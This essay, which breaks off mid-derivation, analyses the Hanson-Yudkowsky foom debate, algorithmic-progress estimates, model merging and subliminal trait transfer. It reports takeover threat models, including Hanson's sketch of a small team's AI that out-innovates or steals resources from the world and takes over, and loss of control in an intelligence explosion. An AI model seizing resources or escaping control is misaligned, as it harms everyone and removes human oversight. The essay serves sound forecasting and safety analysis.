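# Whether one AI project can keep the gains from its insights to itself

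## The question and the debate that posed it

In writing about the future of artificial intelligence, a takeoff is a stretch of very fast growth in what AI systems can do. People who expect one argue about how fast it would be. They also argue about where it would happen: inside one project that leaves the others behind, or across many projects that speed up together. The argument about where took its standard form in late 2008, in a long exchange of blog posts between Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, reprinted the posts along with some of their comments on each other's work. ("Foom" was their slang for an AI very quickly improving its own abilities.)

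On 24 November 2008, in the last paragraph of his post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky claimed that programmers who understand something deep about how intelligence works might gain "discontinuous advantages", meaning advantages that arise in a sudden jump, over programmers without such insights. Much of the post is about why insights are so powerful, but it gives no reason to think that the other programmers would continue to lack them. This is the weak point of the claim as it stands. Yudkowsky's own example of an insight is calculus, which anyone can now learn from a textbook.

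### Insight, cascade, cycle, recursion

An insight, in Yudkowsky's sense, is knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. A physicist who knows calculus, for example, can answer many questions about motion without needing a separate trick for each. For contrast, Yudkowsky imagined creatures that evolve the ability to add 5 to things, later the ability to add 6 to odd numbers, and then more special cases until these cover almost everything in their environment. They never acquire the insight, which would be general addition.

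In a cascade, one advance makes further, different advances possible. Yudkowsky's example in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* is farming, which kept people in one place and made repeated trade possible. That trade led to records of debt, which led to writing. A cycle is more regular because the same step repeats, with the output of each round becoming the input to the next. In the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, each fission set off an average of 1.0006 further fissions, which was enough to double the neutron intensity every two minutes.

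Recursion occurs when a system's output feeds back into the process that designs the system. Yudkowsky illustrated it on 1 December, in another of the posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted. His example was an AI that stores its memories using some algorithm X. If the AI is asked to write a better memory algorithm, the job looks like any other programming job, but the AI can install the result in itself. A slightly better system then takes on the next job.

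Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond. Someone who spends the interest each year collects a total that grows linearly, y = m·t. Someone who reinvests it gets growth proportional to the total so far, dy/dt = m·y, so the total grows exponentially, y = e^(mt). Yudkowsky did not think equations like these could describe a real self-improving AI, but he used them to show why a new feedback loop should break old trends. Hanson objected that Yudkowsky had picked out two factors that speed each other up and left out the rest, including diminishing returns. He wrote that dozens of factors usually feed each other's growth, and that the usual result is ordinary exponential growth with rare jumps to a faster rate.

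An insight by itself gives a single jump. Yudkowsky noted that nobody can repeat Newton's step and get a calculus twice as powerful. A follower therefore has a fixed gap to close. But an insight about intelligence may make the next insight easier to find, and then the gap can grow while the follower is still working on the first one.

### Local and distributed takeoff

In a local takeoff, one project's capabilities grow very fast while other projects fall behind. In a distributed takeoff, many projects grow very fast together because they learn from and trade with each other. Yudkowsky wrote in his collected exchange with Hanson that most people who objected to the foom scenario objected to "fast", while Hanson objected to "local". Hanson also expected fast growth, with the next great transition in economic history bringing a doubling time of between a week and a month.

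Common definitions of takeoff measure its speed and leave open whether one company or many produce it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives two. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the clock time from human-level AI to superintelligent AI. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one.

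Yudkowsky gave the fullest early sketch of a distributed takeoff on 3 December 2008, when he tried to guess what Hanson had in mind. He described a large and varied population of AIs, each at or above human level in its own field but none good at everything. They trade knowledge and even skills, and together with their owners and the surrounding economy they improve at a compounding rate that none could achieve alone. Yudkowsky warned that he might be criticising a straw man. He also did not expect the scenario to happen, partly because AIs of different designs would struggle to use each other's improvements.

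Hanson, a critic of the local picture, gives a good short statement of it in a passage reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016). In it, a small team has one AI system and resources that are tiny on a global scale. The team finds a big innovation in the AI's architecture, which quickly leads to several related ones. Within days to months, the AI is better than the rest of the world put together at innovating or at stealing resources, and it takes over. Hanson thought this read like a super-villain comic, but he named the premise it depends on, an undiscovered set of innovations that one team could find first "and then keep secret from others for long enough".

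How long a project would need to keep its gains to itself depends on the speed of the takeoff. In a December 2008 post near the end of the debate, Yudkowsky wrote that even a takeoff lasting two years would be fast enough to support his argument. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping security for two years may be difficult "but is hardly unheard-of".

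The answer can depend on what counts as a "project". In Hanson's 2016 passage, it is an AI system plus a small team. It could also be a company whose teams share everything, in which case a takeoff can be local to the company and distributed within it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers rival nations. It grants that an intelligence explosion, where AI at one level of capability rapidly makes the next level possible, could quickly open a large gap. But it argues that a decisive strategic advantage, roughly a lead large enough to dominate every rival, also requires a single agent to stay in control of the leading systems, and that an intelligence explosion makes losing control more likely. A takeoff could therefore be local without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage.

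### Three things that can spread

Suppose a laboratory trains a model that is very good at chemistry and uses it to design a drug. If patients everywhere take the drug, the benefits of a product have spread. If the laboratory rents the model to other firms for their own chemistry, the use of a capability has spread. If a rival learns how the laboratory trained the model and what it plans to try next, the know-how to make the next advance has spread. Only the spread of know-how determines which kind of takeoff occurs. The laboratory could cure patients everywhere and rent its model to many firms and still pull away from everyone, since none of them could build the model's successor.

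Renting a capability can help a customer gain know-how, which blurs the line between the two a little. A firm could use a rented model for AI research, for example, but it gains the relevant know-how only if it ends up able to build a better system of its own. Yudkowsky's sketch of Hanson's view combines the spread of knowledge with the spread of gains, since its AIs trade knowledge and the gains flow to trading partners all over the economy. The gains could flow without the trade in knowledge. Both may also stay inside the project for a while. On the rapid-takeoff view that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes, the acceleration could happen inside AI laboratories before much economic deployment.

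Some terms from present-day AI make the routes more concrete. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up the trained model. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. Training compute is the total computation used to train a model. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Someone who downloads a model's weights can use the capability and study it closely, but does not thereby get the recipe for a successor or the compute to train one.

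How far a follower is behind can be measured as a lead, which is how much more capable the first project is than the next at a given moment, or as a lag, which is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gave a lag when it put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. The lead that corresponds to a given lag depends on how fast capability grows. If capability doubles every year, a follower one year behind is half as capable as the leader, but if it doubles every month, the leader is about 4,000 times as capable as that follower (2¹² = 4,096). We also can't tell from a short lag whether the followers copied the method, bought it or rediscovered it themselves.

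### The forecasts of 2008

Hanson described the dispute in "Setting the Stage", a post from 18 November 2008 that he and Yudkowsky place before the main debate in their book. He wrote that they seemed to agree that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that deep insights can be powerful compared with fitting trends. He thought they disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance at less than 1% and read Yudkowsky as putting it at over 10%. In his reply in the book, Yudkowsky credits the idea of an intelligence explosion to I. J. Good, and neither confirms nor corrects Hanson's estimate of his view.

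The tenfold gap between these numbers is decent evidence that the two men disagreed a lot in 2008, but poor evidence about what either should have said of a modern laboratory. They were estimating the chance that one hand-coded AI would make an enormous jump without warning. Hanson guessed that emulations, meaning software copies of real human brains, would come before hand-coded AI, and he later remarked that in a world of emulations a new AI would have many more strong creatures to beat. That belief lowers his figure whatever he thought about insights spreading. The event also leaves out some takeoffs that would be local by any sensible standard, such as one that gives a year's warning or one that starts inside a company already far ahead. And today's leading models get their abilities from training rather than from code written by hand.

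Hanson's and Yudkowsky's numbers reflected different methods. Hanson relied on the economics of growth, whose concepts many researchers had tested on many cases. Those concepts suggested to him that a single suddenly superpowerful AI was pretty unlikely. He thought Yudkowsky relied on his own concepts, which had not been tested in this way. Yudkowsky answered that a past record is a weak guide once the causes that produced it change. If human engineers produced the old rate of progress, he saw no reason to expect the same rate from minds that run a million times faster.

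### What makes the winner's margin large or small

A list that Hanson had posted two days before "Setting the Stage" is more useful here than the percentages. In "Friendliness Factors", also among the posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted, he imagined several firms competing to make the next generation of some product, a lawnmower or a cell phone. What makes the best firm much better than the second best, or than the average? He named fifteen factors. Yudkowsky agreed with them and suggested others, and Hanson edited the list to take many of these in, so the version in the book is partly joint work. Grouped by their effect on the gap, the fifteen look like this, with two of Yudkowsky's additions that stayed outside the list:

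| Effect on the gap | Factors |
|---|---|
| Widen it | Unequal resources; earlier wins that help a firm win again; a resource that is cheap to seize and defend; long or costly effort before anyone compares results; lumpy design (quality depends on a few crucial choices); legal barriers to sharing. Yudkowsky adds structure variance (competitors of very different design) and recursivity (how fast a competitor's output becomes its own input or changes its structure) |
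| Narrow it | Firms that need inputs from each other; information leaks; shared standards; anti-trust action |
| Mixed, or change what the gap means | More competitors (the best beats the second best by less, and the average by more); deals to share gains (firms tolerate a wider gap but also share more information); separate niches, where all may survive; demand that is more or less sensitive to quality; network effects, where users want the same product whatever its quality |

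Hanson's argument relied on information leaking. He wrote that the form of life now on Earth seems to have wiped out every trace of any other, whereas farming and industry produced much less inequality between winners and losers. He attributed the difference mainly to information having become leakier, in part through shared standards, and took this as a good sign for the future. Economists call such leaks spillovers, meaning knowledge that reaches others without the originator receiving its full value. His historical evidence is thin, because it consists of three very different transitions, and leakiness as the cause is his own interpretation.

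Yudkowsky focused mainly on structure variance, recursivity and how a self-improving competitor's wins build on each other. He thought these explained why human brains took over the planet and why the team of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, did not. He added that competitors share less when their values differ and when they see the race as having one great prize. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood recursivity and did not see why AIs should build on earlier wins any more than human teams with good tools do.

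Neither man estimated the sizes of the factors, so we can't tell from the list who was right. Some factors also counteract each other in ways the list doesn't show. It includes lumpiness, the degree to which total progress comes from a few large advances, among the factors that widen the gap. But if a project's whole advantage is one large insight, a single leak can give it all away, while copying ten thousand small improvements would take a rival much longer.

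Whether an insight gives one project a local takeoff turns on four questions:

1. How large are single insights, next to the mass of small improvements that a working system also needs?
2. Can anyone else use them, or do they work only inside the system that produced them?
3. By what routes do they get out: sale, imitation, independent discovery, a departing employee, a thief?
4. How fast does the leader grow in the meantime?

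## How much of progress comes from a few large insights

If AI improves through many small steps, a project that keeps one insight secret gains only a small lead, however well it guards the secret. Hanson and Yudkowsky both came to see the question of how much progress comes from large insights as central near the end of their collected debate. Hanson wrote on 7 December 2008 that he suspected it all came down to how powerful architecture is in AI, and how quickly people can find insights about it. Yudkowsky wrote the next day that he had been asking himself how much of the AI problem "compresses to large insights" and how much is unavoidable detail.

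### Engelbart and the thousands of small insights

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which finds a set of tools that are good for improving each other. It keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. If a head start in ideas could put a small team far ahead of everyone else, this team was a good candidate. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson thought the team's tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving those tools.

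Hanson doubted that Engelbart's team would have done much better even if Engelbart had travelled forward in time and seen a demonstration of modern tools. A few more key ideas wouldn't have been enough, he thought, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. A secretive project is therefore at a disadvantage. It can still read what other people publish, but nobody outside is using its tools, finding their faults and fixing them.

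This is one case, and the money ran out, so we can't infer from it what a well-funded team would have done. But it shows that someone can see what to build years before others do and still not get a runaway lead.

### Why a mouse might be the wrong test

Yudkowsky replied that "a computer mouse isn't recursive enough". A computer might help with some of the work of designing computers, but a mouse doesn't design a better mouse, and people still do most of the work. In terms of Fermi's reactor, each improvement leads to less than one further improvement, so the reaction dies out.

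Yudkowsky's example was an optimizing compiler, a program that translates other programs into fast machine code. If running it on itself makes it 20% faster, it can do 20% more optimizing in the same time. The next version is then 24% faster than the original, the one after that is 24.8% faster, and the total gain approaches 25%. Yudkowsky wrote that the outcome might have been different if each click of Engelbart's mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. On his view, the size of an insight depends on what it improves. A better method of thinking is a larger insight than a better pointing device because it improves all the knowledge that comes from it, rather than a few office tasks.

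Hanson asked whether an office worker with modern computers was really only 10% more productive than one with the tools of 1950, even at making better computer tools. He also saw no reason to reserve the word "recursive" for changes to mental architecture, since many past innovations had widened the range of things people could deliberately change. Yudkowsky answered that only gains which go back into making better tools count, and he doubted that computer science would be far behind without the mouse. Neither man had a measurement to support his position. Yudkowsky's second reason for Engelbart's failure was that it was hard to stop others from using much of the interesting knowledge. That is a spillover, so Yudkowsky was conceding part of Hanson's case.

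Yudkowsky accepted that recursion alone was not enough either. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, could rewrite its own rules of thumb, including the rules for rewriting rules. It became champion at the war game Traveller but then stopped making progress. Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky had ignored Lenat's own explanation, which had led Lenat to spend the following years on Cyc, a huge hand-built store of everyday knowledge.

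### Alchemy, chemistry and masses of detail

Yudkowsky made his general case for compact insights in the post "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", where he argued that a field can look like endless detail simply because nobody understands it yet. He compared AI researchers who hoped to build intelligence without understanding it to alchemists, who memorized libraries of things to do with acid. Chemistry must have looked like a mass of unrelated facts at the time, but the work became much easier once scientists understood what was going on.

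Hanson commented that some systems are a mass of details, and that to master them you must master the details. He said anyone counting on future insights should ask how often such insights occur and how many AI would need, and he found the record so far unencouraging. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether a group of a given size could find them in reasonable time. He was right to separate the questions, and the answer to both must be yes for a local takeoff to happen. Compact insights that take a whole field a century to find would not put any one project ahead.

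Hanson calculated that twenty insights, each making a system twice as effective, would together make it about a million (2²⁰) times as effective. He thought this was still "nowhere near enough" for one project to take over the world, and he asked what evidence there was for a dense series of such insights, either in AI research or in evolution. As evidence from evolution, Yudkowsky pointed out that a chimpanzee's brain has a quarter of the volume of a human's, yet four chimpanzees do not equal one human. He inferred that the difference in ability does not come from brain volume.

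In an interview eleven years later, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson said that the literature on human uniqueness pointed to several modest brain improvements rather than a clear difference in architecture. He added that evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would influence him, so the two men at least agreed that this kind of evidence mattered.

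### Is AI lumpier than other fields?

By 2019 Hanson was arguing more generally that progress in other fields is not very lumpy, and that AI progress should be about the same. He gave AI Impacts three pieces of evidence. Citations are distributed in much the same way in every academic field, and the few most-cited papers receive a fairly small fraction of them. The performance of the best locomotive has sometimes jumped since about 1800, but the largest jumps make up a small part of the total improvement. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that many people took as a sign of sudden progress, was a lump about as large as earlier ones in computing. He also said that big insights usually need many small matching ones before they work, which smooths out their effect.

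The citation evidence is weak because how often researchers mention a paper is a poor guide to how much it improved anything. Hanson also allowed that fields might differ in some more fundamental way that citations don't show. Records of performance are better evidence. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, quote Katja Grace's 2013 survey of progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. Grace found that improvements tended to be incremental and formed "a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years". She warned that the data were noisy and that fields with good records are probably the ones that progress fastest.

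Smooth progress over years does little to rule out a local takeoff, though. The kind Hanson described takes days to months, and a curve with one point a year can look smooth while a single team is eight months ahead.

### Converting an insight into years

There is a simple way to put an insight on the calendar. Suppose that algorithms ordinarily improve so that each year the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls by a factor g. After t years it has fallen by gᵗ. An insight that cuts it by a factor m at a stroke is therefore worth the t for which gᵗ = m:

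t = ln m / ln g

A follower lags by this much if it never gets the insight but otherwise improves at the ordinary rate, with the same computation as the leader. The lag does not shrink by itself, because the leader is improving too.

Two estimates of g are in common use. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fits an equation to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which larger models, more training data and the passage of time each lower the error in predicting text. In the paper's preferred version, the computation needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, an efficiency gain of roughly 3x a year. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3x to 1.8x a year.

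*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability number for each model. It estimated how much extra computation raises capability by comparing models of different sizes that share a training recipe, and attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to algorithms. Its central estimate of algorithmic progress is 6x a year, with a range from 1x to 50x. The range is so wide because the study had only three suitable model families, all from Meta. The estimate from one family is 4x a year, and from another it is 20x.

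| Saving in computation (m) | g = 1.8x a year | g = 3x | g = 6x | g = 50x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 years | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 3.9 years | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 7.8 years | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 1,000,000 (Hanson's twenty doublings) | 23.5 years | 12.6 | 7.7 | 3.5 |

A tenfold insight is worth about 2.1 years at 3x and 1.3 years at 6x, but the data are consistent with anything from about seven months to four years, or longer if g is close to 1. The two central rates don't prove that progress sped up between the studies, since each lies within the other's range. The bottom row also assumes that Hanson's "twice as effective" means half the computation, which it need not. Still, it is strange to call a lead of eight or twelve years nowhere near enough.

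Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the transformer, the 2017 neural-network design on which today's language models build, cuts the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7). They equated this saving to nearly two years of the field's algorithmic progress.

### One large insight, or two

Fitting a trend to hundreds of models gives the total gain from better algorithms but doesn't reliably show which innovations produced it. To identify them, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, took a small modern transformer, swapped its newer components for older ones and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same error. Most changes saved less than a factor of 2. Together with the move from the LSTM, the usual design for language models before the transformer, the changes they tested saved a factor of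 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap, whereas Hanson's calculation of a factor of a million from twenty doublings assumes no overlap.

Even with published estimates for better data and a few other changes included, the total came to about 76x, compared with about 22,000x implied by the 2024 trend. To look for the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with computation. The advantage was 7.9x at an easy error threshold and 29x at a harder one. Extrapolation puts it at 77x at 2017 computation levels and 352x at 2023 levels.

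A second change also brings larger gains at larger scale. Developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Correcting the balance, as DeepMind's "Chinchilla" paper recommended in 2022, gives a 3.7x gain at 2023 levels. Everything else in the reconstruction gives 2.6x. Multiplied together with the transformer's gain, these make a total of about 3,360x between 2012 and 2023. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total and the two large changes together for 88%.

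Progress is very uneven on this estimate, with the transformer alone supplying 72% of eleven years of progress, or about eight years' worth. The 2024 study put its contribution at nearly two years. The estimates differ mostly because this one lets the transformer's advantage grow with scale. The figure of 352 could be far off, because it extrapolates from experiments on models with at most about 29 million parameters to training runs of 1.3 × 10²² operations. The two changes still accounted for most of the gains when the team varied the gap between the LSTM and transformer trends by 25% in either direction. More careful tuning of large LSTMs might narrow that gap, and the experiments did not test the effect of data.

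If the result is even roughly right, Hanson's picture of the locomotive, where the biggest jumps are a small part of the whole, doesn't fit the efficiency of language-model training. His point about matching small insights holds up better. Gundlach and colleagues note that several changes with small savings make training more stable, and that others shorten training or make very large runs feasible without reducing the number of operations. A transformer reaches its 352x gain only in a very large run, and the percentages don't count the work of making that run succeed.

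The usual value of g in the conversion formula already includes the large insights that spread to everyone. A follower shut out of both large changes would have had only the remaining 2.6x gain over eleven years, or about 9% a year. At that rate, a tenfold saving takes around 26 years. Including the published estimates for data and for tokenizers, which split text into units, shortens this to about ten years, though both estimates are very uncertain. The figure of one to two years for a tenfold insight therefore applies only to a follower that misses one insight and shares in all the others.

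A more recent candidate for a large insight is the reasoning model, which works through many intermediate steps before it answers. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025) that this change was equivalent to using ten times as much training computation, though each answer takes more computation to produce. It is one of the tenfold insights in the table.

### Know-how and computation in the gap between developers

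All this is about progress over time, whereas a lead is a difference between developers at one moment. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is There "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure what the leading companies know that others don't. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their training computation and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They then fitted

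log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(computation) + period + developer + remainder

The period term measures progress that all developers share. The developer term measures the "secret sauce", meaning whatever makes one company's models consistently better than expected given their computation. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

Across all 809 models, computation explains 32% of the variation in scores, the developer about 14%, and the individual model 47%, with shared progress making up the rest. Among the ten or so major developers, computation explains 45%. The developer's share ranges from 14% to 34% depending on which models the sample includes. Company know-how therefore matters, but usually less than computation, and in the full sample each accounts for less of the variation than unexplained differences between individual models. Within a single company, a model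 at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets 41 times as much out of its computation as one at the 10th. Some of that gap must come from specialization and errors in the data, but it also suggests that companies don't apply their best know-how evenly, or don't fully know what it is.

Computation contributed most to progress at the frontier. The log-odds rose by 2.5 between Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last. Mertens and colleagues attribute +2.9 to computation, which grew about 5,000-fold, +0.7 to shared progress, +0.3 to the difference in company know-how and −1.3 to the models themselves. By these figures, GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model. The balance is different among small models, where the computation that major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold, with secret and shared know-how contributing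 about equally.

The conversion formula can also express the companies' secrets as years of progress. The developer terms imply that OpenAI used computation about 2.2 times as efficiently as Meta, which equals roughly nine months of progress if efficiency grows 3x a year, or five months if it grows 6x. The largest estimated advantage, about 61x over small developers, would equal 3.7 years at the slower rate or 2.3 years at the faster one.

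These numbers need a lot of caution. OpenAI's developer term is 0.81 with a standard error of 0.69, so the data can't distinguish it from no advantage over small developers, and the same is true for Anthropic and xAI. The method measures know-how worst at the companies most likely to pull ahead, partly because they publish so little. For many of their models, the computation figures are outside estimates, though computation still came out as the main driver at the frontier when the team dropped those estimates. The developer term also includes effects other than know-how, such as distillation from a larger model, whose computation the formula doesn't count.

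The sample also leaves out reasoning models, and it ends in March 2025. When Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models, frontier progress depended less on scale, although scale remained the largest factor. Shared progress was worth 7.5x over the whole period, but the estimates for the middle and last periods are almost equal, so nearly all of it came between the first period and the middle one. Shared progress in non-reasoning models may have stalled in 2024, or three periods may be too few to tell.

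A deeper reason not to read "80–90% computation" as "know-how hardly matters" is that the formula gives every developer the same return on computation. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, that return is high because of the transformer, which practically every language-model developer was using by late 2022. However large an insight is, it cannot explain differences between developers who all have it. Mertens and colleagues measured the know-how that companies still kept from each other after the largest insight had spread, so we can learn little from their result about what the transformer would have been worth to a company that had kept it secret.

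### Insights that pay off only at scale

If a few large insights account for most progress, and they pay off mainly in very large training runs, Hanson's scenario of a small team with tiny resources becomes harder to believe. At small scale, the transformer's advantage was under a tenth of what the extrapolation gives for 2023. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm could even do worse than its rivals in small tests and better in large ones. A team that could only afford small tests might therefore discard the decisive insight.

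A project with a lot of computation gains more from the same insight than a project with little, and it can recognize the insight by testing it at scale. It also has less to fear from leaks to the many outsiders who lack the computation to use what they learn. It needs secrecy mainly against the few projects with comparable hardware, but there secrecy matters a great deal, because each of them could make full use of a leaked insight.

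Available computation also limits how far recursive self-improvement can go. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts two simple models of capability C, algorithm quality A and training computation T. In the usual model, C = A·T, so an AI that makes its algorithms a thousand times better becomes a thousand times more capable on the same hardware. In an extreme alternative, better algorithms raise capability in proportion only while T is greater than A. If a project has A = 5 and T = 10 and its AI suddenly raises A to 1,000, the project's capability only doubles until it gets more computation. A rapid series of insights about intelligence would face the same limit.

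The truth is probably between the two models, since some of the savings found in the small-scale experiments don't depend on scale. And the ceiling limits gains only once algorithms have caught up with hardware. A project with far more computation than its current algorithms can use, such as T = 10,000 with A still at 5, would get the whole two-hundredfold gain at once.

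## Whether one AI system can use another's improvements

A rival with plenty of computation could learn about a leader's insight and still gain nothing if the insight works only inside the system that produced it. Yudkowsky made this argument in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", a post in his book with Hanson. The argument doesn't depend on secrecy. He expected a single system to go through takeoff alone even if its neighbours were willing to trade.

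### Why Yudkowsky expected gains to stay put

He started from the claim that a capable AI would be a generalist. Human abilities, he wrote, come off production lines that run through the whole mind. An AI that matched people at biology research but could do nothing else would be like an economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs. A generalist can do its own mental work, so it has less need to buy that work from specialists.

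An AI project would also find little to buy. In 2008 a programmer could get a database of chess games, but that is raw data, and nobody sold ready-made concepts or skills to plug into a new program. Yudkowsky imagined two AIs that each see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further thoughts on it, so their thoughts are "effectively written in a different language", even if both run the same source code. Different architectures make sharing even harder. And the cheaper computing gets, the easier it is to give each system the data and let it learn for itself. Yudkowsky allowed that designers might build a family of AIs specially to trade with each other, and that superintelligences could probably translate in the long run.

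Changes to code face the same barrier, because an AI can edit its own program far more easily than it can adapt the edit for an AI with a different program. Abstract insights are easier to share, and Yudkowsky thought a new general algorithm for a task that many minds perform might be well worth selling. But the buyer would have to understand what the algorithm is for and rebuild it to fit its own design, and an AI that can do that can already do AI theory. He expected takeoff to begin before there were many such AIs to trade with.

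Yudkowsky wrote that if takeoff happens in a world like that of 2008, where the projects aiming at general intelligence had "completely incommensurable architectures", self-improvements "will definitely stay put, not spread".

The step about insights is the weakest because it covers only insights passed on by AIs. Human researchers could already do AI theory in 2008, and a person who understands a new algorithm can build it into any number of systems, even if the systems don't understand it. Insights can therefore spread between projects long before AIs can trade them. The step becomes strong again if AIs start finding improvements faster than people can follow.

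### Hanson's reply: standards and content

Hanson replied three days later in "Shared AI Wins" that almost every new technology starts out in many styles and then settles on one that later looks obvious. People once built steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes. As builders learn what works and more of them adopt it, the popular design becomes a standard, competitors compete on small variations, and those who keep an unusual design tend to become marginal. Hanson took the variety that Yudkowsky saw at conferences as evidence only that visionaries like to pursue their own approaches. Companies that write commercial software try much harder to match standards and share code.

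Hanson also thought that an AI would need a great deal of content as well as a good structure, as a cell or an economy does. He argued that groups that share standards can accumulate content, and that loners who start from scratch rarely beat them. He called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence. Yudkowsky asked in the comments whether a human baby gets raw data. Hanson replied that it does, but that it also inherits expectations about which patterns matter, and that adults spend years telling it things. In his view, an AI would have to inherit large parts of what humanity has accumulated.

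Hanson assumes that no single builder can outproduce everyone who shares the standard. That was a safe assumption about software companies. It is less clear whether it would hold for an AI that does its own research, and he and Yudkowsky were arguing about a closely related question.

### The architectures converged

About fifteen years later, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a post scoring both men's predictions from the debate, found that architectures had standardized much as Hanson expected. Neural networks had replaced most other approaches, and a very large share of them were transformers. An improvement to the transformer could help with speech recognition, image recognition and language at once, which is the opposite of the situation described in Yudkowsky's condition.

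Software converged too. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, fine-tuned models from Alibaba's Qwen series and Google's Gemma series with the same freely available library. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of data.) Nobody had to write a new method for each company's model. They used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them:

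W = W₀ + (α/r)·B·A

W₀ is one of the model's original weight matrices, B and A are thin matrices, r is their shared inner dimension, and α sets the size of the correction. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, W₀ holds 16.8 million numbers, while a correction with r = 8 needs only 65,536. A developer can train a correction to improve a model at a task and give it to anyone who has the same base model. Open-weight models have therefore created something close to what Yudkowsky said nobody could buy in 2008: learned content that plugs straight into a system.

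The correction works only with the model it was made for, though. It adjusts the particular numbers in W₀, and the same positions in another company's model hold numbers that do a different job. The shared standard lets everyone use the same method of adaptation, but the resulting corrections aren't interchangeable.

### Merging models

Merging combines the weights of several trained models without training on any further data. One simple version starts from a base model W₀ and two descendants, W₁ and W₂, that developers have fine-tuned for different tasks. It adds up what each descendant learned:

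W = W₀ + λ₁(W₁ − W₀) + λ₂(W₂ − W₀)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much of each to include. *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026) traces a long line of such methods and finds that behaviours can often be added, subtracted or scaled in this way. It also finds that the methods largely assume a shared base or at least a compatible structure. The post that scores the debate counts merging as evidence for Hanson, since two image generators can be combined sensibly by averaging their weights. But its example is a pair of generators with a common architecture and common training data. Yudkowsky had said that AIs on one architecture by the same programmers might pass content around "with a fair amount of work". He overestimated the work, but merging within a family is the exception he had allowed.

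Recent attempts have loosened the requirement slightly. *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (2026) merges language models of different sizes by padding the smaller one or trimming the larger one until their dimensions match. This worked more often than people would expect, but the pairs all came from the Qwen family and so probably had much in common besides their basic design. *Exploring Heterogeneous Model Merging Approach for Complex Knowledge Transfer* (2026) tries to merge specialist models into a general Qwen model, for tasks such as ranking search results or writing code. It notes that distillation can already transfer knowledge between architectures, but only with data and further training.

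### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

A series of experiments on "subliminal learning" tests Yudkowsky's apple example more directly. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues released the first results in 2025 and published them in *Nature* in April 2026. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers that never mentioned owls. They then trained a second copy of GPT-4.1 on those lists. According to EFE's *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados*, the second copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, against 12% for a copy trained on numbers from a GPT-4.1 without the preference. The effect appeared mainly when both models came from the same original model. The preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

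A short calculation shows why a common origin would matter. Suppose teacher and student start from identical weights, and a small change δ to the teacher's weights gives it the preference. On unrelated prompts, the teacher's outputs shift by about Jδ, where the matrix J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. If training reduces the squared difference between the student's outputs and the teacher's, one small step of size η changes the student's weights by about

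η·Jᵀ·J·δ

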